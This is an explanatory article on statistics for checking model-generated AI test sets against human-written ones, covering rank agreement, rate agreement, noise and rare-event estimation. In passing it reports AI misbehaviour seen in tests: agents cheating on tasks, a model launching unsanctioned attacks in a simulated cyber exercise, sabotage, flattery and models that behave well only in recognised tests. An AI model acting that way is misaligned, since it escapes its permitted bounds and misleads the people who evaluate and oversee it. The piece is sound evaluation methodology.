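# Rank agreement and rate agreement between generated and human-written evaluation sets

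## Two ways to compare a generated test set with a human-written one

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test each model before release and often afterwards. Some tests measure capability, such as whether the model can repair a piece of software or answer a hard question about a passage. Others measure conduct, such as how often the model flatters a deluded user, cheats on a task or resists shutdown. People used to write nearly all of these tests by hand, but language models now write many of them. When a model writes a test to replace or extend one that people wrote, there are two reasonable standards for whether the two tests agree, and a test can meet either standard while falling far short of the other.

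### The parts of a test

An *evaluation set*, or suite, is a collection of prompts or scenarios that a tester runs on a model, together with a rule for scoring the responses. A prompt may be a single question. A *scenario* is a longer set-up that gives the model a role, some background documents, and perhaps a simulated user who argues back or a simulated email account to operate. Testers usually run each item several times because a model may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, as the AI company Anthropic explains in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

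A *judge* then decides what happened in each run. For a coding task, the judge can be a short program that checks whether the repaired software works. For flattery and deception, the judge has to read the output, and is usually another language model working from written criteria. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to check any automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which nine countries and the European Union pool their testing methods.

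A model's *behaviour rate* is the share of runs in which it shows the behaviour being tested. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, includes the rate at which AI agents (models that act through software tools) cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In early December 2026, this rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. A reader can use these figures to rank the models (Astra cheats less than Neon) or to see how often each one cheats (Neon does so in about one run in twelve).

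### Why developers have models write the scenarios

Good scenarios are slow and expensive to write. According to *EvalBuilder* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test in which an agent works on one task for hours needs a sealed-off computing environment, automated checks, and experts who decide which behaviours to measure and keep revising the test as new failures appear. A model writes scenarios much faster. Anthropic reports that four sets covering 16 models took only a few days to conceive, refine and generate with Bloom, a tool that writes and runs behaviour tests from a researcher's description.

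The size of a test set also matters, particularly for rare behaviours. If a behaviour occurs in 0.8% of runs, a tester who runs the model a hundred times should expect to see it less than once. Running the same dozen scenarios repeatedly would produce more cases, but they would only show how the model acts in those dozen situations.

Tests also become too easy as models improve. Worse, a test may leak into the text on which developers train the next model. The Network's guide warns that a model trained on a test's contents, or even on its format, may score higher than it would on unseen material. A model trained on a safety test could therefore behave well in the published scenarios and nowhere else. Gray Swan's researchers guard against this by writing their own benchmarks and keeping the items private. Another defence is to write new scenarios for every round of testing, which is practical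 only when they are cheap to write. This works until somebody publishes the new scenarios. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, the technical account of that tool, worry that models will get better at recognising tests if generated scenarios end up in training data.

A last reason is that simulation lets evaluators test for dangerous conduct without harming anyone. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wanted to know whether the model would attack targets outside the bounds of a cybersecurity exercise. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), language models simulated the entire exercise, so none of the attacks hit a real target. Astra attacked at a higher rate than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

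### Why a generated set needs checking, and against what

A model can write a hundred scenarios that read well but test the wrong thing, or test the right thing with questions that are too easy, and reading through them may not reveal the problem. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two human-written reading tests, DROP, which asks for reasoning about quantities in a passage, and CondaQA, which asks what follows from a negated statement. After many rounds of rewording the instructions, one of the researchers judged 88.7% of the new DROP questions and 72.8% of the new CondaQA questions valid. Sixteen language-processing researchers then compared samples of generated and human-written material, in random order, and generally preferred the generated material for how well it followed the guidelines. But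 when Gill and colleagues ran five models on both versions of the tests, the generated versions were mostly easier.

So the check has to involve running models on both sets. The generated set is compared with a *reference*, usually a human-written set and sometimes a record of how people use a model. The reference can be wrong too. Gupta and colleagues point out that researchers generally do not know how common a behaviour is in the models they test, which is why they are testing, and people who write scenarios have habits and blind spots. If a generated set disagrees with a human-written one, either could be at fault, but the disagreement does show that a tester who swapped one set for the other would get different results.

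The distinction between generated and human-written sets is not always clear. For *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a test of how models behave under pressure, people reviewed every machine-written scenario and filtered for realism, suitable difficulty and fit with the behaviour being tested. Such scenarios still count as generated, since a model produced the situations and people only decided which to keep. But filtering may well bring them closer to what a person would have written, and generated sets can differ a good deal in how much filtering they received.

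### Same order, or same rates?

Once a tester has run a generated set and a human-written set on the same group of models, each model has two behaviour rates, one from each set. The sets have *rank agreement* to the degree that they put the models in the same order, from best behaved to worst. They have *rate agreement* if they give each model the same rate.

A generated test set can have strong rank agreement or strong rate agreement with a human-written set and still lack the other. Below are the behaviour rates of four imaginary models on a human-written set and on two generated sets meant to measure the same misbehaviour.

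| Model | Human-written set | Generated set 1 | Generated set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 20% | 5% |
| B | 4% | 34% | 4% |
| C | 6% | 44% | 3% |
| D | 20% | 75% | 20% |

*Invented figures. Each is the share of runs in which the model misbehaves, so lower is better.*

Generated set 1 ranks the models in the same order as the human-written set, with A behaving best, then B, then C, and D far behind. But its rates are all much too high. A misbehaves in one run out of five instead of one out of fifty, and D in three out of four instead of one out of five. Someone who saw only this column would think all four models misbehave routinely, although three of them do so in 6% of runs or fewer on the human-written set.

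Generated set 2 gets B and D exactly right and misses A and C by three points each. Yet it reverses the order of A, B and C, so C looks like the best of the three when it is the worst on the human-written set. These three models are within four points of one another, so errors of three points are enough to reverse them. D is too far from the rest for errors of that size to change its rank.

The table cannot settle which generated set is better, because that depends on how the set is used. A developer who wants the best behaved of A, B and C would choose well with set 1 and badly with set 2. But a developer who refuses to release any model above 10% could rely on set 2 and would have no use for set 1, which puts all four models above that limit.

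Real tests show both patterns. On the generated DROP questions, all five of the models that Gill and colleagues tried kept the order they had on the human-written questions, while their scores rose by between 17 and 24 points. That is generated set 1 in a milder form. The counterpart of set 2 comes from Zhu and colleagues, who asked AI agents to build small, cheap substitutes for two expensive benchmarks. One agent's substitute for SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, missed the reference scores of ten models by only 3 points on average, the smallest error of the ten substitutes in the study. It put 43% of the pairs of models in the right order. Tossing a coin for each pair would do better on average. (Both studies scored correct work rather than misbehaviour, but nothing in the distinction between order and amount depends on that.)

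### What has to match before a comparison means anything

All of this assumes that the columns of the table measure the same thing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine where that assumption fails in tests that try to trick models into breaking their rules. In their medical analogy, no one would accept a trial that compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, however many patients it enrolled. They argue that similar mismatches are common in AI testing and easy to miss because both figures have the same name.

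A generated set and its reference must first measure the same behaviour. The label "sabotage", for example, can cover different behaviours. The sabotage set of Gupta and colleagues explicitly instructs the model to pursue a hidden harmful goal, because it measures whether the model can do so unnoticed. A set without such an instruction measures whether the model sabotages anything unprompted. We could not infer from a gap between the two rates whether a model or a person had written the scenarios. Individual items can also miss the behaviour. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts from a published test that treated any compliance as a breach of OpenAI's rules on political activity. Complying with one prompt would clearly break the rules, but seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless.

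The scoring rule has to match too. Gupta and colleagues have a judge score each run from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and count the run if the score is at least 7. *Pressure Reveals Character* uses a pass mark of 4 on its own scoring. Neither rule is wrong, but their figures cannot be compared until someone rescores one set of transcripts by the other's rule. According to the Network's guide, prompts and settings may sometimes vary between models, for instance to get each one's best work, but the criteria and the judge should always stay the same.

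Even a shared judge can mislead, because its mistakes may fall unevenly. Suppose a judge catches some fraction *t* of the runs in which the behaviour really occurred and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the runs in which it did not. Then

measured rate = *t* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate).

Chouldechova and colleagues give the case of two models that both have a true rate of 50%, scored by a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. Their measured rates still differ by fourteen points, at 46% for the first model and 60% for the second. This happens if the judge catches 76% of real cases and wrongly flags 16% of the other runs for the first model, against 90% and 30% for the second.

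False alarms distort measured rates most when the true rate is low, as developers hope it is. A fairly good judge, with *t* at 90% and *f* at 3%, would turn model A's 2% into 4.7% but model D's 20% into only 20.4%. If the human-written set had a more careful judge than the generated one, a tester might attribute a scoring error to the scenarios.

The unit is the last of these and the easiest to overlook. When Gupta and colleagues repeated a test of whether Claude models favour themselves in judging tasks, their figures differed from those in Anthropic's system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model's testing), partly because the units differed. Anthropic reported the *change* in how often a model chose an option once that option carried the model's name, while Gupta and colleagues reported the share of runs in which the model chose itself. If a model goes from choosing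 an option 25% of the time to choosing it 30% of the time, the change is five percentage points, or a fifth, and the final rate is 30%. All three figures are correct, but comparing any one with another would be meaningless.

Repeated attempts cause the same problem on a larger scale. A model that succeeds in 75% of single attempts will succeed in all of three attempts about 42% of the time, and in at least one of the three about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison of two attack methods that gave one method a single try per request and counted the other as successful if any of 392 tries worked. Over 392 tries, an attack that works 1% of the time will work at least once in 98% of cases.

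The same arithmetic can produce rates like those in the invented table. Suppose a tester runs every scenario in the human-written set ten times and reports the share of scenarios in which the model misbehaved *at least once*. If each model is equally likely to misbehave in every scenario, models A to D would score about 18%, 34%, 46% and 89%. The first three figures are within two points of those for generated set 1, even though the scenarios are still the human-written ones.

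## Rank agreement: how it is measured and what can inflate it

Once two sets are comparable, a tester can measure their rank agreement over a *panel*, the group of models run on both. Three statistics are commonly used, and all of them can be high even when the generated set doesn't separate similar models well.

### Pairwise accuracy, tau and rho

The simplest measure is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of model pairs that both sets put in the same order. A panel of *N* models contains *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so the four models in the invented table make six. Generated set 1 orders all six as the human-written set does. Generated set 2 also puts D last but reverses the three pairs among A, B and C, so its pairwise accuracy is 50%.

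*Kendall's tau* puts the same count on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders):

tau = (pairs ordered alike − pairs ordered oppositely) / all pairs.

Set 1 has a tau of (6 − 0)/6 = 1, and set 2 has a tau of (3 − 3)/6 = 0. *Signal and Noise* (2025) shows that if there are no ties, tau equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus one. The share of reversed pairs is therefore (1 − tau)/2. Converting a reported tau to this share helps readers avoid mistaking tau for the share of pairs ordered correctly. A tau of 0.9 means that 5% of pairs are reversed, and a tau of 0.5 means that 25% are. The substitute for SWE-bench Verified that ordered 43% of pairs correctly has a tau of about −0.14.

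Ties complicate this, and safety tests produce many of them because several well-behaved models may all score 0%. A tied pair counts as neither alike nor opposite. The usual remedy is a version called *tau-b*, for which *Don't Pass@k* (2025) gives the formula:

tau-b = (pairs ordered alike − pairs ordered oppositely) / √[(*P* − *T*₁)(*P* − *T*₂)],

where *P* is the number of pairs and *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the numbers of pairs tied on the first and second set. Suppose a third generated set finds no misbehaviour at all in A, B and C, and a rate of 20% in D. It orders three pairs correctly and leaves three tied. Plain tau is 3/6 = 0.5, but tau-b is 3/√(6 × 3) = 0.71. That looks respectable for a set that cannot distinguish A, B and C at all.

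*Spearman's rho* is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks. Without ties, it reduces to

rho = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / [*N*(*N*² − 1)],

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Set 2 moves A from first place to third and C from third to first, and leaves B and D where they were. The squared differences add up to 8, so rho is 1 − 48/60 = 0.2.

Rho squares the differences in rank, so it penalises one large displacement more than several small ones. If two sets rank ten models and disagree about the order of five pairs, tau is 0.78. Rho is 0.94 if the five reversals are separate swaps between neighbours, but 0.82 if they come from one model dropping five places. A tester worried about badly misjudging a single model might prefer rho, though tau is easier to interpret.

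The coefficients also need different cut-offs. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, found that one research team set its threshold for agreement at 0.8 and another at 0.7. In their own comparison, tau was about 0.2 lower than the ordinary correlation between scores, so whether two benchmarks met a threshold could depend on the choice of statistic alone.

### Sampling noise and the ceiling it sets

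A measured rate is an estimate from a limited number of scenarios, and two models with similar true rates can easily come out in the wrong order. Suppose one model misbehaves in 10% of all the scenarios that a tester might have written, another does so in 12%, and the tester runs each model on 100. A measured rate has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the true rate and *n* the number of scenarios. If the two models' errors are independent, the variance of the difference between them is the sum:

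0.10 × 0.90/100 + 0.12 × 0.88/100 = 0.00196.

The square root of this is 0.044, so the measured difference has a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points. The true difference is only 2 points, or 0.45 standard deviations. A normally distributed quantity falls more than 0.45 standard deviations below its mean about 33% of the time, and the tester will therefore rank these two models wrongly about one time in three. (They tie in roughly 8% of cases, which this figure splits evenly between right and wrong.) The same calculation for other gaps and sample sizes gives:

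| True rates | 100 scenarios | 400 scenarios | 1,000 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 12% | 33% | 18% | 8% |
| 10% and 15% | 14% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 10% and 20% | 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

*Chance that the measured rates put two models in the wrong order.*

If both models are tested on the same scenarios and tend to fail on the same ones, part of the noise cancels and the chances are somewhat better than this.

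When two test sets are compared, both are noisy. If each set orders the 10% and 12% models correctly with probability 0.67, the two sets agree 56% of the time, when both are right or both are wrong. They disagree the other 44% of the time, even if one person wrote both sets from the same instructions.

This limits the agreement that any generated set can reach. When a noisy set is compared with a fixed ranking, a pair that the set orders correctly with probability *P* adds 2*P* − 1 to the expected numerator of tau. *SALUS* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for turning questions into database queries, uses this to avoid counting pairs that are too close to order reliably as real agreement or disagreement. When both sets are equally noisy and independent, the contribution shrinks to (2*P* − 1)². For the human-written set in the invented table, with 100 scenarios per model, the expected tau between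 that set and a fresh sample drawn the same way is then about 0.7. A generated set with the right underlying rates would do no better on average. With 1,000 scenarios per model, the limit rises to 0.98.

Before attributing a tau of 0.7 to flaws in a generated set, a tester should measure how consistently the human-written set ranks the models. The usual way is to split the human-written set at random into two halves, rank the models on each, and repeat. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of 108 data tables for methods that learn from tables, does this with 54 tables in each half. The two rankings agree at a tau of about 0.86, which means that 7% of pairs change order between halves. Full benchmarks are less noisy than halves, and extrapolating from smaller sizes gives an estimated tau of about 0.9 between two benchmarks of 108 tables each. Either benchmark's ranking should agree more closely than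 that with the ranking from unlimited data, because only one of those two rankings is noisy.

Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, measured the ceiling by subsampling. Their tool finds existing test items that fit a use somebody describes, such as answering questions about Hinduism. They ranked eight models on the items it found and on a specialist benchmark for the same use, then checked how well a random sample of the specialist benchmark, as large as the set of found items, reproduced the full benchmark's ranking. Any shortfall below that level needs an explanation other than sample size. For some uses there was hardly any, but for others the found items turned the ranking upside down. (A random sample shares its items with the full benchmark, which makes this ceiling slightly too high. Separate halves avoid that problem.)

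Testers can also correct a correlation for noise by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. A test's reliability is its correlation with a fresh version of itself. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published tests of persuasiveness on the same fifteen models. Eight of the tests were reliable, with split-half figures between 0.82 and 0.99, but the average rho between them was only 0.25. Correcting for noise raised it to 0.29. Using more scenarios would barely have raised the correlation, because the tests rank the models differently for reasons other than noise.

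The ceiling can be low even when a set has many items. Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, split the competition's sales records into halves of more than 15,000 series each. On the official scoring rule, the rankings of the top five entrants correlated at 0.29 between halves. The rule gave extra weight to products and totals with high sales, so a few series decided the result. With a simple average over all the series, the correlation was 1.00. A large safety test could have the same weakness if a handful of scenarios produce nearly all the misbehaviour.

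### Models that are easy to tell apart

Sampling noise makes agreement look worse than it is, but including very different models in the panel makes it look better. Suppose the tester adds four models to the invented table, with misbehaviour rates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% on both the human-written set and generated set 2. The panel now has 28 pairs, and set 2 still reverses the same three. Its tau rises from 0 to 0.79 and its rho from 0.2 to 0.90, although it orders A, B and C no better than before.

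Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, show this with real data from a 2024 competition between 75 retrieval systems, which search a collection for passages relevant to a query. The organisers scored the systems twice, once with people labelling which passages were relevant and once with a language model labelling them. The queries were the same both times, so this tests machine-made labels, not machine-written test items, but the statistical problem applies to both.

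The two rankings had a tau of 0.89, which is about as high as the agreement between human labellers. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, cite an earlier comparison in which two independent sets of human labels ranked systems with a tau of 0.90, and they suggest 0.9 as a minimum standard for machine labels. But some of the 75 systems were so poor that any sensible labelling would put them last. When Clarke and Dietz removed the weakest 15, tau fell modestly to 0.84, and they accept that the rankings still broadly agree. A tau of 0.89 over 75 systems implies about 150 reversed pairs out of 2,775, and 0.84 over 60 systems implies about 140 out of 1,770. Tau fell because removing the weak systems took away around a thousand pairs, of which only about 1% were reversed.

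Among the top 20 systems, tau was 0.51, which means the two sets of labels ordered nearly a quarter of the pairs of systems differently. The system ranked first on the machine labels was fifth on the human labels. Another system was fifth on the machine labels but 28th on the human labels. Clarke and Dietz's team had built it to exploit the scoring by having a language model judge passages for relevance and then ranking the passages by those judgments.

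The fall from 0.89 to 0.51 can't fairly be blamed entirely on the machine labels, because the best systems are close together and their order is noisy under any labelling. Clarke and Dietz allow that noise may explain some of the differences, since people judged only 27 queries. The right comparison for a tau of 0.51 among the top 20 systems is the agreement between two sets of human labels, or two samples of queries, on the same 20 systems, because the highest agreement that can be expected is also lower within this narrower group.

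Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, avoid the problem by reporting agreement separately for each size of gap between models' scores. They cut large benchmarks down to a few questions and found the smallest gap at which the short version ranked two models correctly at least 80% of the time. With ten carefully chosen questions, this was 6 points on both BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Although the two short tests could separate models equally well by this measure, tau was 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard and 0.43 on GPQA, probably because the models' scores ranged from 25% to 75% on the first but only from 21% to 45% on the second.

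Developers mostly compare models with similar scores. When Yauney and colleagues looked only at 32 models of the same size on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, 51% of the pairs were within 5 points of each other. No 25-question version of the test could reliably order pairs that close. In the persuasion study, too, most tests put the smallest models near the bottom but disagreed about the rest. Average rho was 0.35 among the ten mostly smaller models that Dementaviciute and colleagues ran on their own machines, and 0.00 among the five frontier models.

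A wide panel can also make two tests agree because both measure general ability. Two of the persuasion tests, one about changing an opinion and one about eating less meat, correlated at 0.56, but at −0.01 after Dementaviciute and colleagues controlled for each model's general capability. Similarly, a generated safety test that actually measures how well a model follows complicated instructions could agree with the human-written test as long as the more capable models in the panel were also better behaved.

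### Small panels

Four models can be ordered in only 24 ways, so a random ranking has a 1 in 24 chance of exactly matching the order from the human-written set. It has a 1 in 6 chance of getting at least five of the six pairs right, for a tau of 0.67 or more. The five models that kept their order on the generated DROP questions are better evidence, since a random ranking would have only a 1 in 120 chance of producing that result, but reversing a single pair among five models lowers tau from 1 to 0.8.

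Perlitz and colleagues measured how much the choice of models affects rank agreement by drawing many random panels from the same pool. With the smallest panels, the standard deviation of tau approached 0.25. Agreement between Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers, and MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the number of models. They recommend at least ten models, and preferably more.

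With only ten models, a rho of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.95 by the standard approximation, so the true correlation could be anywhere from weak to nearly perfect. With thirty models, the interval is about 0.6 to 0.9. Two unrelated rankings of fifteen models will have a rho above 0.5 or below −0.5 about one time in twenty.

Researchers can compute an interval for the coefficient by resampling either the scenarios or the models. Resampling the scenarios shows how much the coefficient might change if somebody wrote more scenarios of the same kind and ran the same models. A developer who wants to use the generated set on next year's models needs the interval from resampling the models, which shows how much the coefficient might change with a different panel. This interval is often wide. For the eight reliable persuasion tests, it ran from 0.00 to 0.50 around the average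 of 0.25.

Even an interval over models can be too narrow if many of the models are related. A developer's small, medium and large models share training data and methods and may behave alike, so counting them as three independent cases overstates the evidence. For this reason, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which compared 56 benchmarks on 53 models from 31 families, resampled whole families instead of single models.

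### Swaps at the top and the bottom

Tau and rho treat all positions alike. If two sets rank ten models identically except that they swap first and second place, tau is 0.96, the same as if they swapped ninth and tenth. A developer choosing the best-behaved model would pick the wrong one in the first case and be unaffected in the second. The effect of one swap also depends on the length of the list, as Hewamalage and colleagues point out. Swapping the top two entrants gives a rho of 0.9 in a list of five and 0.9999 in a list of fifty.

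Their remedy is to recompute the coefficient for the top 5, 10, 20 and 50 separately. Perlitz and colleagues give similar advice for language models, having found that benchmarks almost never agree on the top three. This helps, but one ranking has to be chosen to define the top. Clarke and Dietz used the human labels, so their top 20 leaves out the most serious error in their data, a system that ranked 28th on those labels but fifth on the machine ones. For a generated safety test, it makes sense to check both the models that behave best on the human-written set and the models that *appear* to behave best on the generated one, because a badly behaved model that scores well on the generated set shows up only in the second group.

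### What to report with a coefficient

Readers can interpret a tau or rho only if they also know the size of the panel, the spread of its scores, a confidence interval and the noise ceiling. A useful report (with invented figures) might read: "Over 16 models from nine developers, tau was 0.71, with a 95% interval over models from 0.45 to 0.88. Rates on the human-written set ran from 1% to 34%, and half the models were below 5%. The noise ceiling, which is the tau expected between two fresh samples of the human-written set, was about 0.80. Among the eight models with the lowest rates, tau was 0.30 and the ceiling was 0.55."

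The overall rank agreement of 0.71 is close to its ceiling of 0.80, so the generated set is nearly as useful as a second human-written set for sorting good models from bad ones. Among the better eight models, however, it reverses the order of about 35% of pairs, compared with about 22% expected from noise alone, so a developer should not rely on it to choose between two of them.

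## Rate agreement: how it is measured and how close is close enough

Tau and rho ignore the size of the rates, so generated set 1 has a perfect tau although its rates are far too high. To measure rate agreement, a tester has to compare the two rates for each model directly. Subtracting one rate from the other works well for common behaviours, but rare behaviours require dividing one by the other.

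### Differences in percentage points

The *mean difference*, or *bias*, is the generated rate minus the human-written rate, averaged over the models in the panel. For set 1 the differences are 18, 30, 38 and 55 points, so the bias is 35.25 points. For set 2 they are 3, 0, −3 and 0. Its bias is zero even though it is wrong about two models, because the overestimate for A cancels the underestimate for C. The *mean absolute error* drops the signs before averaging, which gives 35.25 points for set 1 and 1.5 for set 2.

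Subtracting the bias would correct set 1 only if the set were wrong by the same amount for every model. Here, subtracting 35.25 points gives A an impossible rate of −15% and leaves D 20 points too high, so the tester also needs to know how much the differences vary between models.

The standard tool for this comes from medicine, where researchers often want to know whether a new instrument can replace an old one. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, proposed plotting each subject's difference between the two measurements against their mean. Plotting the difference against either measurement alone produces a spurious slope. Horizontal lines mark the mean difference (the bias) and the *limits of agreement*, which lie two standard deviations of the differences above and below it. If the differences are roughly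 normally distributed, about 95% of them fall between the limits.

The limits of agreement are −4.9 and +4.9 points for set 2, and +4 and +66 points for set 1. The plot for set 1 would also show the difference increasing with the average rate, from 18 points for A, whose two rates average 11%, to 55 points for D, whose rates average 47.5%, so a single bias figure describes that set poorly. Four models are also far too few to estimate the limits precisely. By Bland and Altman's formula, the 95% confidence interval for set 2's upper limit runs from about −2 to +12 points.

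In *Evaluating RAG-Fusion with RAGElo*, Rackauckas, Câmara and Zavrel (2024) used this plot to compare a language model's scores with experts' scores for answers about a chipmaker's products. The bias was only 0.12, but the limits of agreement were −1.17 and 1.41. They concluded that the model's scores were good enough to rank systems but needed calibration before being treated as equivalent to ordinary scores. Those limits describe single answers. A system's average score would be more accurate because scattered errors partly cancel, but averaging over more answers would not remove the bias.

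### Correlation is not agreement

Researchers often report the Pearson correlation between two sets of scores as evidence that the scores agree. On the invented table, this correlation is 0.97 for set 1 and 0.95 for set 2, so set 1 has the slightly higher correlation despite having 23 times the mean absolute error. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow some straight line, but the rates agree only if the points lie on the line where both rates are equal. Bland and Altman point out that if you double every reading from an instrument, the doubled readings have a correlation of 1 with the originals.

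Bland and Altman's own data came from 17 people who blew into two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. The readings correlated at 0.94, but the limits of agreement were about −80 and +76 litres per minute, when most readings were between 400 and 650. Bland and Altman judged this unacceptable for clinical use. Correlation also rises with the range of the sample, just as rank agreement rises when a panel includes models that are easy to tell apart. Removing model D from set 2 changes the correlation from 0.95 to −1.

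Lin (1989), in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility*, offered a coefficient that does penalise departures from the line of equality:

concordance = 2 × covariance / [variance₁ + variance₂ + (mean₁ − mean₂)²].

It reaches 1 only if every pair of measurements is identical. Hutson and Yu (2021), in *A robust permutation test for the concordance correlation coefficient*, describe it as the Pearson correlation multiplied by an accuracy term, which drops below 1 when the two sets of measurements have different means or different spreads. For set 1 the calculation is 2 × 139/(50 + 408.7 + 1,242.6) = 0.16, and nearly all of the loss comes from the gap between the means. (The variances and covariance here divide by the number of models. Some software divides by one fewer, which would give 0.20.)

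| Measure | Generated set 1 | Generated set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | +35.25 points | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | 35.25 points | 1.5 points |
| Limits of agreement | +4 to +66 points | −5 to +5 points |
| Pearson correlation | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Concordance | 0.16 | 0.95 |

*Agreement with the human-written set in the invented table.*

Concordance separates the two sets, but it still depends on how spread out the panel's rates are. If the tester removes D, set 2's concordance falls from 0.95 to −0.8, while its mean absolute error only rises from 1.5 points to 2. The negative figure is justified in this case, because set 2 is less accurate than guessing 4% for each of the three remaining models, which would give an error of 1.3 points.

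Small panels are also a problem for measuring concordance. When Hutson and Yu simulated ten pairs of uncorrelated measurements, the standard test for concordance indicated agreement in 9% to 20% of cases, depending on the distribution, instead of the intended 5%. There is also no settled standard for a good concordance value. *Infrared Imaging of the Brain-Eyelid Thermal Tunnel*, a study of thermometers for children, cites one scale on which anything above 0.8 is excellent and then applies another on which anything below 0.90 is poor. Mean absolute error is easier to judge because it is in percentage points.

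### Ratios for rare behaviours

Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.01% of runs on the human-written set and 0.1% on the generated set. The difference is 0.09 percentage points, which would barely affect any average that included the models above. But over a million conversations, the first rate would produce 100 incidents and the second 1,000. The *multiplicative error*, the larger rate divided by the smaller, is 10.

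Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, use this measure for OpenAI's forecasts of how often its models will misbehave after release. They chose it because they care most about errors large enough to change the expected number of incidents substantially. In the invented table, set 1's multiplicative errors are 10, 8.5, 7.3 and 3.75. Set 2's are 2.5, 1, 2 and 1, so it looks less accurate than it did by mean absolute error, which was 1.5 points. Its rate for A is 2.5 times what it should be, and its rate for C is half what it should be.

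Multiplicative error is the same for those two mistakes, although a safety team would worry more about C. To keep the direction of the error, a tester can take the logarithm of each rate, calculate limits of agreement as before and convert them back. Bland and Altman recommend this when differences grow in proportion to the measurements, because the converted limits are ratios. For set 2 they are 0.28 and 4.0, so the generated rate could plausibly be from about a quarter of the human-written rate to four times that rate.

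Ratios mislead when rates approach 100%. If a model misbehaves in 90% of runs on one set and 99% on the other, the multiplicative error is only 1.1, but the model behaves well in 10% of runs on the first set and 1% on the second. When rates are this high, the tester should compare the rates of good behaviour.

A rate of zero makes the ratio infinite or undefined. Williams and colleagues avoid this with *Jeffreys smoothing*, which replaces *K* cases in *N* runs with

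smoothed rate = (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1).

If the rate for *K* cases in *N* runs is estimated as (*K* + 0.5)/(*N* + 1), no cases in 100 runs becomes 0.5/101, or 0.50%, and three cases becomes 3.5/101, or 3.47%. The multiplicative error between them is 7. Laplace smoothing, an older method, uses (*K* + 1)/(*N* + 2) and gives 4. Neither answer is wrong, because each method corresponds to a different assumption about the rate before any data came in. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that assumptions meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting results when the count is zero.

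Smoothing can make two sets appear to disagree when their observed rates are identical. If a model never misbehaves in 100 generated scenarios or in 1,000 human-written ones, its smoothed rates are 0.50% and 0.05%, an apparent tenfold error. A tester should mark such cases as undetermined instead of including them in the average error.

For formal tests, Williams and colleagues use a score based on probability. It treats one rate, *p*, as a forecast and measures how surprising the other set's count would be if the forecast were correct:

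score = −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)],

where lower is better. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 runs on the human-written set. With natural logarithms, a generated rate of exactly 1% would score 56.0. Rates of 0.1% and 1.9% are both wrong by 0.9 points, but they score 70.1 and 58.6. The gap of 11.4 between them means that the observed count is about 90,000 times as probable under the second rate as under the first.

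The score handles a count of zero in the reference without smoothing, and it gives more weight to larger samples. It is less suited to safety because it penalises overestimates more than underestimates. A generated rate of 10%, which is ten times too high, would score 127.3, while a rate ten times too low scores 70.1. The penalty also grows with the rate, so common behaviours dominate an average over many kinds of misbehaviour. Reporting the score with the direction and ratio of each error avoids both problems.

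### How many runs a rare behaviour needs

If a model never misbehaves in 100 runs, its true rate could still be about 3%. A model that misbehaves 3% of the time has a 0.97¹⁰⁰, or roughly 5%, chance of producing no cases in 100 runs. More generally, after *n* runs with no cases, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is close to 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives this rule for samples larger than 30 and recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

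The figure of 3/*n* is an upper limit, so comparing it with an estimated rate can mislead. A model with no cases in 100 runs has a limit of 3%, while a model with two cases in 100 runs has an estimated rate of 2%. Comparing those figures would favor the second model, even though it is the only one that misbehaved. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing these two methods when comparing risks.

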